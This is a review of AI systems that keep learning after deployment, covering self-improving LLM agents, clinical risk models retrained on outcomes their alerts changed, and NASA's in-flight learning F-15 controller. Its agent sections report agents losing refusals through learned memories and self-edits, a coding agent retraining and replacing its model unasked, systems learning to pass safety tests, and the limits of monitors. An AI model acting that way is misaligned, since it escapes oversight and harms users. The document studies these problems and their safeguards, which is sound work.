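| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues think this is because memories of successful work describe how to finish a task but never when to decline one. Giving the agents more of these memories at once made them less safe. Storing memories of refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse harmless requests.

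Some of the rise occurred because the agent became more competent. In a separate test with household tasks, 18 to 39 per cent of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose because the memories helped the agent format its commands correctly, which let it complete harmful tasks that it would previously have failed.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with a copy that could not learn. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records, and ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT 5.6 Luna. The learning agents could revise their instructions, memory or tools during five ordinary tasks before facing five safety tests. The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their copies failed none.

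That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the copy passed and the learning agent failed. A fairer count includes every candidate test the search tried. On that count, learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and their copies failed 833 (24 per cent). The learning agents also completed more of the final tasks (47 per cent against 36 per cent), so a deployer who measured only completed work would see an improvement.

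### Whether safety training can survive further training

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, provides the best evidence in the other direction. Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to act safely on simulated tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. A second round of training rewarded only helpfulness. Plaut then calculated

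persistence = [Safety(both rounds) − Safety(helpfulness only)] / [Safety(safety only) − Safety(helpfulness only)]

A value of 0 means the second round removed all the benefit of the safety training, and 1 means all of it remained. The result was 0.84, although Plaut had expected a large loss.

Safety in this experiment mostly meant taking care over legitimate requests, whereas Shao and colleagues mostly measured refusals of harmful ones. The second round of training was also the last, and it penalised the model for moving away from its safety-trained version. The study is good evidence that a single, restrained retraining need not undo safety training, but it provides little evidence about an agent that learns from its users for a year. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that repeated rewards for breaking the rules quickly eroded aligned behaviour, and that current training methods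 gave limited protection.

### A limit on distance from the evaluated state

According to the Oxford post, none of the four possible responses it lists is fully developed. One is to require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and to evaluate it again if it moves too far.

Someone has to decide what to measure. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate, but it does not show which behaviour has changed. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, compare decisions instead. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect, and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration so that nobody can redraw it later. The old and new versions then process the same traffic, and the developer estimates

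leakage = P(the two versions decide differently | the input is outside the declared area)

The developer can test for leakage without knowing the right answers. Suppose the developer wants to show that leakage is below 2 per cent. If it were exactly 2 per cent, the chance of seeing no changed decision in 149 inputs would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5 per cent. A clean run of 149, meaning one with no changed decisions, is therefore fairly strong evidence if the developer fixed the number in advance. A developer who watches the count and stops when it looks good needs a stricter test. Usama and Qadir's main method requires a clean run of 451.

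Ordinary updates did badly at keeping changes within the approved purpose. After training on medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed 22.1 per cent of its medical answers and 9.9 per cent of its other answers. Accuracy on the non-medical questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would not have detected the problem. Adding a KL penalty to training, calculated on a sample of unlabelled questions with the old version as the reference, sharply reduced leakage into non-medical answers. Updates could then pass at a 5 per cent limit after a few hundred to a few thousand inputs, although one of two models lost part of its small medical gain.

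The allowances add up over a series of updates. If each update may change 2 per cent of all decisions outside its declared area, the total allowance reaches 100 per cent after 50 updates, and the guarantee no longer limits anything. At Composer's pace, that would take about ten days.

The main objection is that the method needs clear-cut decisions, such as multiple-choice answers, while most of what an agent does is closer to open-ended chat. In such chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's replies, and no update passed.

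### Logs of what the system learned

An update log would record what the system learned, when, and from what source. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends versioning both memories and checkpoints, and tracing each harmful decision to the memory, tool output or update that preceded it. It also recommends making memory rollbacks auditable separately from weight rollbacks.

Much of this already exists for memories. Letta, a company that sells a self-improving agent, has built agent memory on git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. *DoppelVet* (2026) describes a method that compares an agent's proposed update with an alternative before the agent keeps it. Logs can also help after a failure. Shao and colleagues used them to trace their service agent's collapse to one refund.

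They are much less useful as a warning, because every entry may look harmless, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. When an agent learns by updating its weights, a log can list the training data but not what the model learned from them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a general version of this objection. If two runs can leave identical records even though only one has drifted from its goal, no monitor that sees only the record can classify both correctly. More observations or a clearer goal can remove the ambiguity. For the shoe shop, that might mean checking the agent's refunds against a written refund policy.

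### Separating what learns from what stays fixed

The Oxford post also suggests building systems in which the parts responsible for safe behaviour stay fixed while other parts learn. An assessor would check that the fixed parts were identical to the approved ones and that the system still behaved safely.

Products that learn only by storing memories already have a crude way to preserve their safety training, since it sits in weights that do not change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) attempts a finer method, which lets a model update its own weights while the released file stays the same. A released model's test reports, security reviews and outside approvals are all tied to one exact file, and the paper treats losing them as the main drawback of learning while in service.

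Qwen3-Coder's refusals fell by 45 percentage points even though its weights stayed the same. Separating safety from skill inside the weights is harder still, because training for either one changes the same numbers, and the Oxford post points out that no barrier keeps them apart. The agent must also be unable to change the fixed part. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it was maintaining, without instructions to do so.

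### Continuous certification

Under continuous certification, approval would depend on a stream of results from the system in service, including repeated safety tests and measurements of live behaviour. A regulator could see these results in real time.

Current practice is mostly inside companies. Foundry's customers can set baselines for an agent's quality, safety, speed and cost, and have experts rate records of its work. According to Dotson, each improvement then becomes the next baseline. This has the same weakness as replacing the reference version after every release, because small losses can accumulate unnoticed. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1 per cent loss of safety per generation, too small to set off most alarms, adds up to about 40 per cent after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The 1 per cent rate is assumed, not measured. Keeping the originally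 approved version as a second baseline would expose such a loss.

Live monitoring has had some success. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before it acts. In a test on Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of failures that came from changed instructions or memories, but only 55 per cent of those from changed tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool.

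The most serious objection is that repeated tests can become training data. A system that learns from all its conversations will also learn from those with evaluators, and may learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Das and colleagues avoided this by switching learning off during safety tests and never showing the agent its safety scores. A regulator could similarly test a copy of the system with learning switched off.

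That does not solve the whole problem, because the provider still sees the results. If it releases only versions that pass, and trains the next version from the one that passed, the test shapes the system even though no model trained on its questions. Usama and Qadir show that reusing the same test data then requires a much stricter standard. With four candidate versions per update, the permitted chance of a false pass must be more than 1,000 times smaller by the fifth update. Alternatively, the provider can use fresh test data each time. Ordinary traffic can supply this for common tasks, but very few users ask for help with a biological weapon, so experts would have to keep writing new questions on that subject.

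The Oxford post expresses the hope that evaluators will eventually look inside the model and check whether the mechanisms that produce refusals are still there. Current methods for finding such mechanisms assume that the model is not changing.

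## Hospital prediction models that retrain on outcomes they have changed

The invented shop tool went wrong because recruiters' clicks are a poor stand-in for how people do in a job. Hospitals seem to have better data, because their records usually show whether earlier patients died or got worse, and a model can learn from those outcomes to predict which patients are at risk. But hospitals use such a model so that staff can prevent the outcomes it predicts. When staff succeed, the record shows a patient with alarming signs who did well, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

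### How a successful alert becomes a misleading record

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within two days and alerts a nurse if the risk is 30 per cent or more. Every year the hospital admits 1,000 patients with low blood pressure and fast breathing. Before it had the model, 400 of these patients deteriorated a year.

1. The first version, trained on the old records, gives these patients a risk of 40 per cent and flags them all.
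2. Staff treat them earlier and prevent half of the deteriorations, so 200 patients deteriorate.
3. The provider retrains the model on that year's records, in which 20 per cent of such patients deteriorated.
4. The new version gives them a risk of 20 per cent and sends no alerts. Staff return to their old routine, and 400 patients deteriorate.
5. The next retraining finds a risk of 40 per cent again, and the alerts come back.

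The ward alternates between good and bad years. In each bad year, 200 more patients deteriorate than in a good one, even though the same kinds of patients arrive every year.

In the invented ward, training on the whole history delays this fault but does not prevent it. With three years of records from before the model, the estimated risk after n years of alerts is (3 × 40 + n × 20) / (3 + n) per cent. That is 35 per cent after the first year, and it falls below 30 only after the fourth. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites research in which retraining on all past data maintained performance better than updating on recent data alone.

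Retraining has also changed the model's task. The approved version estimated how likely a patient was to deteriorate under ordinary care, while the retrained version estimates how likely that is after staff have had an alert. Nurses still read the score as the risk under ordinary care. This is scope drift, and it is hard to spot because every entry in the training data is accurate.

A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts, and retraining then reinforces it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. The model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so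 doctors don't offer ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts the chance of survival for similar patients at zero. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the fault, because its predictions keep coming true.

The feedback loop depends on how the hospital uses the score. If a high mortality score brings a patient extra care, dangerous signs will look safer in future records, but if managers start using the score to ration treatment, the same signs will look more dangerous.

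### The intensive care simulation

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated the first kind of loop using data on 130,000 intensive care patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and five Mount Sinai facilities in New York. They trained a model on one period, assumed a hospital had used it in the next, and changed some of the recorded outcomes as if staff had acted on its warnings. They varied the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct warnings that led staff to prevent the outcome, from 5 to 75 per cent.

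In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each. They reset its alert threshold each time so that it would flag 90 per cent of the patients who died. A worse model therefore had lower specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. With an effective intervention rate of only 5 per cent, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.48 instead of 0.60, or 468 false alarms instead of 360 for every 900 survivors.

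In the second scenario, a hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, and someone later trains a new model to predict death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so using the first model alters the second one's training data even if the first is locked and never retrained. Of 1,074 deaths in those data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 50 per cent, the records contained 185 fewer deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

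In the third scenario, both models ran at once. When staff act on one model's prediction, they change the patient's condition and can make the other model's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 10 per cent of correct warnings, fewer than 1 per cent of predictions became out of date in this way. When they acted on 75 per cent, 25 per cent of the kidney predictions and 30 per cent of the mortality predictions did.

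The fall in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 is at the top of the range in the version published in a journal in October 2023, which reported losses of 9 to 39 per cent after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The fall is surprisingly large given how few deaths were prevented, and another assumption probably contributed to it. In the main runs, 1 per cent of the patients whom the model had correctly called low-risk died because staff neglected them. In a hypothetical unit with 1,000 patients and 100 deaths, staff using a model with a specificity of 0.60 would save four or five patients, and five or six others would die of neglect. The neglected patients had looked healthy, so a model that must catch 90 per cent of deaths has to flag many healthy-looking people to include them. Vaid and colleagues write that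 retraining did harm even without neglect, but the figures for the lowest rate include the effect of neglect as well as that of successful alerts.

### How many outcomes alerts change in practice

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since October 2020 to predict deterioration on medical wards. Before deciding whether to retrain the model, the researchers followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed staff as the alerts arrived and read the patients' charts. Staff disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and were more likely to act when they agreed.

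The simulation that best matched CHARTwatch had an effective intervention rate of 10 per cent. Each retraining then changed AUC by less than 2 per cent, far less than the 9.5 per cent drop that Vaid and colleagues found at half that rate, but the losses added up over repeated retrainings. This is better evidence about the size of the problem because the researchers based the intervention rate on real patients, although they still simulated the retraining.

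The more outcomes a system improves, the more it would damage its own training data. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results from a randomised trial of CONCERN, an early warning system based on nurses' records, in which deaths fell by 35.6 per cent. Evidence on most systems is weaker. For alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no randomised evidence of fewer deaths. In one study, deaths were 18.7 per cent lower among patients whose alerts staff had confirmed within three hours, but staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to people who are obviously ill. Many hospitals therefore don't know how many outcomes their alerts have changed, which they need to know to judge whether retraining is safe.

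### What a hospital can monitor

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a patient-records software company. Nurses had reported too many alerts, and a hospital committee had the authority to turn the tool off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the problem to data drift, because Covid-19 had changed the patient population and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

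Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied the model's alerts in Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first Covid case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a count of alerts cannot establish that a model has failed. The nurses' complaints were still a good reason to pause the alerts, since even accurate ones can overwhelm staff.

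Other measurements fill some of that gap, but they take longer.

| What the hospital monitors | How soon it has a result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages and test results | Hours to days | A new link between the same signs and illness |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | Days to weeks | Whether the alerts are right |
| Use, such as who opens the score and what they do next | Hours, if the software records it | Why they did it |
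| Outcomes | The period predicted, plus time to collect enough cases | Outcomes that staff prevented |
| Outcomes in each subgroup | Months to years | Harm to groups too small to measure |

Measuring a model's performance in subgroups takes so long because serious outcomes are uncommon. Suppose a hospital sees 20 deteriorations a month and the model catches 80 per cent of them. To estimate that percentage to within about 8 percentage points, the hospital needs 100 deteriorations, or five months of data. For a group that makes up 5 per cent of patients, the same estimate would take more than eight years.

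Inputs can change for reasons unrelated to illness. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to record software can alter what a variable means. They also note that hospitals recorded more sepsis when payment rules rewarded the diagnosis. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to detect failures without waiting for outcomes. The method looks for growing disagreement between predictive models and aims to ignore harmless changes in the data.

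*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release.

### A CUSUM chart, step by step

A hospital that tracks a number every week needs a rule for when to worry. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to put down to chance:

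S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ_0 − k)

The running sum, S_t, rises when this week's reading, x_t, is above μ_0 + k and falls when it is below, where μ_0 is the normal level and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so a long run of low readings cannot hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

In Wong and colleagues' weekly figures, for example, an average of 9.0 per cent of patients had an alert in the eight weeks before the first Covid case, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 0.4 percentage points. A common choice is to set k at half a standard deviation, here 0.2, and h at four or five standard deviations. Using five gives a limit of 2.0. The sum starts at zero in the week of the first case.

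| Week | Share of patients with an alert, x_t (%) | x_t − 9.0 − 0.2 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Third | 15.2 | 6.0 | 7.6 (alarm) |

Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid patient. The CUSUM chart, using these averages for all 24 hospitals, would have signalled up to a week before that decision. If it had been running for the previous eight weeks, it would have carried over a small sum and signalled one week earlier. A share that more than doubles is obvious without a chart. CUSUM is more useful for detecting a small, lasting shift, such as from 9.0 to 9.4 per cent, that no single week would reveal.

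Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Documentation from the software company SAS describes three main ways to set h and k, one of which is to aim for a long average wait for an alarm when nothing has changed and a short one after a shift. The next table gives approximate waits for weekly readings that are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with k at half a standard deviation.

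| Limit h, in standard deviations | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay after a shift of one standard deviation | Average delay after a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 years | 6 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 4 | 6 years | 8 weeks | 27 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10 weeks | 38 weeks |

False alarms often come sooner than the average suggests. When the statistics program SigmaXL simulated a chart with an average wait of 370 readings, half of the false alarms came within 255. Hospital readings are also rarely independent, since one outbreak can raise them for several weeks in a row. A hospital that runs separate charts for 20 groups of patients, with h at 4, should expect a false alarm on one of them about every four months.

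A worse problem with charting outcomes is that the alarm can sound because the model is working. In the invented ward, the first version predicts that 40 per cent of flagged patients will deteriorate, and 20 per cent do. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, using a model whose real accuracy stayed constant. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the proportion of alerts that came true appeared about 65 per cent lower than it really was. A hospital that mistook this for drift might abandon the model or damage it by retraining it. Another research group has adapted CUSUM to allow for treatment, but Ansari and colleagues note that this method becomes less effective as staff trust the model more, which is when the distortion is greatest.

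### What practitioners still cannot monitor

Someone must choose the baseline μ_0 and the threshold h before a CUSUM chart can be used. According to a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, nobody has done this for many AI systems. The researchers held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review. They were also unsure what an organisation should do after detecting an anomaly, a decision for which Michigan already had a committee.

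The report focuses on generative AI, but its findings about people also apply to hospitals. Participants thought feedback between a system and its users got too little attention, and asked how to document the ways people change their behaviour as they use a system. Human factors made up a larger share of their comments than of the published research, which suggests researchers are neglecting a problem practitioners already have.

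How people use a system is especially hard to observe. Logs can record what someone asked a system to do, but they don't reliably show why. Providers often don't know whether their users are doctors, children or carers for the elderly, and one participant said that this "changes the stakes". Employees also use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Pop-up surveys give biased results, because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy. At the hospital with the mortality score, a log might show that a doctor opened the score before a decision about ECMO, but not whether the score determined that decision.

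### Getting clean outcomes back

The cleanest data come from patients whose care the model did not influence. A hospital can get them before launch by recording the model's predictions without showing them to staff. After launch, it can withhold alerts from a random selection of patients. In the invented ward, withholding one alert in ten would leave 100 flagged patients a year without a warning, and 40 of them would deteriorate instead of 20. In exchange for those 20 preventable deteriorations, the hospital would get an estimate of risk accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Retraining on contaminated records would harm 200 people in each bad year, but the hospital could avoid both harms by not retraining the model for a while. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on alerts as part of normal care, withholding them may put patients at risk.

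Randomisation is easier to defend before anyone knows whether the alerts help. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or go without it, but such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes using regression discontinuity for models that keep learning. This method compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are similar except that they didn't trigger an alert. It doesn't require withholding alerts for research, but it provides little information about patients far from the threshold.

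Recording what staff did is less intrusive, and most other remedies depend on it. Vaid and colleagues recommend that the software that delivers a prediction also log whether a doctor acted on it. They concede that a hospital without such software would have to stop using its model until it had some. They used these logs to drop patients from the training data if staff had acted on a prediction, and separately tested giving the model an extra input that marked those patients. Neither method fully restored the mortality model's specificity after retraining. Dropping patients removes many of the dangerous cases that the model most needs to learn from. The extra input can mislead the model because staff treat the sickest patients, so the model learns to associate treatment with danger.

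Colacci and colleagues tried dropping only the patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate, and found that this may help. But it can also overcorrect: in the invented ward, it would remove 800 of the 1,000 patients and leave only the 200 who deteriorated, so the next version would learn that these signs always lead to deterioration.

Ansari and colleagues instead correct the performance figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. For the ward, that means adding 200 prevented deteriorations to the 200 that occurred, which restores the original 40 per cent. In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. But the hospital has to know how well the treatment works, and no test can rule out that an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients has distorted that estimate. The method also applies only when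 outcomes are yes-or-no, each patient gets one prediction, and the model influences staff only through alerts. It can prevent needless retraining, but it does not identify which recovered patients would otherwise have deteriorated.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment. Such a model would give the ward's patients a 40 per cent risk with ordinary care and a 20 per cent risk with early treatment. Retraining could then use records from both before and after the launch without changing what the score means. These models ideally learn from randomised trials. With ordinary records, they need the same untestable assumption about unrecorded differences and a reliable account of what treatment each patient received.

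## Aircraft controllers that learn in flight

An aircraft controller can learn, and go wrong, within a single flight, because the flight computer can compare the motion the pilot asked for with the aircraft's actual motion many times a second. A hospital, by contrast, may need months of records to find out that its model has got worse. NASA tested learning in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in its Intelligent Flight Control System project. In 2006, test pilots flew the aircraft while neural networks updated their weights up to 80 times a second. The networks ran within set limits and could be switched off if they exceeded them.

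### What the networks adjusted

The project aimed to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. An early version, according to SpaceNews, measured the aircraft's characteristics in flight and learned how they differed from those in a network trained beforehand. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control*, describe the second version, which needed no information about what had broken. It worked in four steps:

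1. From the position of the pilot's stick, the computer calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond.
2. A conventional controller moved the control surfaces to produce that response, and corrected for errors.
3. Three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added commands of their own.
4. If the aircraft still did not respond as calculated, the networks' weights changed to reduce the error.

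Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the equations behind the last two steps:

added command = Wᵀ · B

rate of change of W = −G (Z · B + L · |Z| · W)

B is a list of inputs, such as the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, and W is the list of weights. Z measures the error, G sets how fast the weights change, and L pulls them back towards zero so that they don't keep growing. The pitch network had only seven weights. The networks always learned to produce the response calculated in step 1, so learning could not change the controller's task, but it could change how safely the aircraft carried it out.

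### How NASA simulated damage

The engineers used software to simulate two kinds of damage. In one, they froze the left stabilator, a movable tail surface that controls both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitching force and an unwanted roll. In the other, they multiplied the movement of the canards by a factor. Canards are small wings ahead of the main ones, and they normally move with the aircraft's angle to the air to keep it stable. A factor of 1 is normal, 0 fixes the canards in place, and a negative factor moves them the wrong way.

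Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). They flew it at 20,000 feet and three-quarters of the speed of sound, first undamaged, then damaged with the learning off, then damaged with the learning on. Their two tasks were to hold formation with another jet and to keep a gun sight on a jet in a steady turn.

### What improved and what got worse

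Learning helped most with the canard failures. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how close the aircraft was to instability in later flights with larger failures. These failures made the aircraft unstable if the controller's gain, the strength of its response to an error, was too low. The table converts the paper's decibel figures into how far the gain could have fallen before pitch became unstable.

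| Canard factor | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |

With the larger failures, however, the weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a demanding series of stick movements, until one weight hit its limit. The aircraft then followed the calculated response more closely, but the gain had risen so far that it reduced the safety margin against oscillation, which too much gain causes. The system did not measure that margin, so the learning would have reacted only once oscillations began. As with the shop tool's rising keep rate, the measured result improved while something unmeasured got worse.

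Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that with the stabilator frozen, learning generally improved pitch but introduced a tendency to oscillate in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and make the motion worse. With learning on, one pilot rated precise control in roll at 7 in two of three tests.

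Part of the cause was a safeguard meant to stop the networks learning from trivial errors. The engineers had given them a dead zone, a range of errors to ignore, set at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when they simulated a healthy aircraft. As the pitch network learned, one of its weights grew and distorted the roll response. A weight in the roll network could have corrected this by moving from −0.15 to −0.5, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the network did not learn the correction.

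In April 2009, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, traced the trouble further back. One of the networks' inputs was the conventional controller's correction, which rises and falls with the error, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Signals also took about a twentieth of a second to pass between the computers, and the delay caused errors that learning could not remove. As the weight grew, the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation produced more errors, which made the weight grow further. The wide dead zones and weight limits were meant to contain this growth.

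The redesign removed that input, narrowed the dead zones, slowed learning during sharp manoeuvres and made the weights decay. For precise formation flying with the frozen stabilator, the average rating was 4 without learning, 5 with the first design and 3 with the redesign. There were few ratings, but the measurements are consistent with them. In one rolling manoeuvre, the largest error was about 14 degrees a second without learning and 7 with the redesign.

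The pilots were learning too. With the stabilator frozen and the networks off, one pilot first rated the aircraft's handling at 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise flying, but on a later flight he gave it a better rating of 3 for both. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. Since the pilots usually flew each failure with the networks off first, practice may have made the networks look better than they were.

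### The limits around the learning

**Limited authority.** The networks could only add to the conventional controller's commands, and each weight had a maximum and a minimum.

The learning software ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers mainly feared a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface rapidly to an extreme position and holds it there. They added a monitor that kept each network's command inside a moving window. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as necessary. The window moved slowly, which allowed for lasting changes such as rebalancing a damaged aircraft. If a command reached the edge, the monitor held it there, stopped the learning and started a timer. The networks switched off after a tenth of a second at the edge in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw.

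The networks operated only between 15,000 and 35,000 feet, between 0.55 and 0.95 times the speed of sound, and within limits on angles, turning rates and acceleration. For the 2006 flights, the engineers also chose only manoeuvres whose predicted load was no more than 70 per cent of the aircraft's design limit.

If the aircraft left the envelope or the monitor's timer ran out, the flight computers automatically switched back to the conventional control laws. The pilot could also disengage the networks.

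Larson and colleagues found in simulation that the envelope was not enough. When a hardover pitched the nose up, the acceleration limit switched the networks off at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration was unacceptable but never reached the limit, so the networks stayed on. With the moving window, acceleration during the pitch fault peaked at about 2.3 g. In flight, Bomben and colleagues reported no needless disengagements during normal flying and a few during aggressive flying.

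These results have two major limitations. First, the engineers set the window's speed separately for each type and size of simulated failure, but a pilot whose aircraft is actually damaged may not know what has failed. Second, disengaging returned the pilot to what Bomben and colleagues call the baseline aircraft, apparently without the simulated damage. After real damage, the conventional controller would have to fly the damaged aircraft, which the networks were meant to help with.

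### Run-time assurance

The F-15 is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one nears a safety boundary. The simple controller has to take over early enough to recover from the worst thing the complex one could do before the switch.

Suppose a drone with a learning controller must stay above a minimum height. Let h be its height above that floor and v its speed of descent. The delay before the fallback takes effect is τ, the worst downward acceleration the learning controller can cause is a, and the upward acceleration the fallback can produce is b. The fallback takes over as soon as

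h ≤ vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the height the drone could lose during the delay. The last is the height it loses while the fallback stops the descent. If the drone is descending at 20 metres a second, the delay is half a second, a is 5 metres per second squared and b is 4, the sum is 10 + 0.6 + 63.3, or about 74 metres. If the monitor waited to act until the drone reached the floor, the drone could end up about 74 metres below the floor. The F-15's 6 g limit failed for the same reason.

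A slower monitor or a weaker fallback needs a wider margin. With a delay of two seconds, the switch must happen at about 163 metres. If the delay stays at half a second but the fallback is half as strong, it must happen at about 137 metres. The method also requires a floor that someone can state in metres, an instrument that measures height, and a fallback that works from every state in which it might take over.

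The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, includes run-time assurance among the research topics in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. The roadmap raises the question of why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main controller. For many systems, the backup is safe but less useful. For example, a drone that can only level off and climb can't deliver a parcel. The question is harder for a damaged F-15, because the backup may not be safe either.

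### What regulators allow

The FAA's roadmap treats locked models, which it calls "learned AI", separately from online learning, which it calls "learning AI". A company may collect data while a learned system is in service and use it to retrain the system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The roadmap has no equivalent of the US scheme for approving planned changes to medical devices in advance.

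The FAA writes that qualifying every version of a learning AI is impossible, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It suggests this might need new regulations, such as requirements for continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification. It also calls the work "a lower priority" and expects it to remain at the discovery stage, the earliest, for more than three years, until at least mid-2027.

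Similarly, the March 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that are frozen at approval and excludes online learning. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards domain-specific requirements by September 2026. These could eventually cover online learning, but the 2024 guidance gives companies no way to get it approved.

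The FAA was not consulting on a route to approve systems that learn in flight in late September 2026. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September. The FAA's roadmap gave no completion date for the aviation industry's standard, which comes from the SAE G-34 committee and its European partner EUROCAE. That standard deals with learned AI, which does not keep learning in use, so even when finished it would not settle how to approve a system that does.

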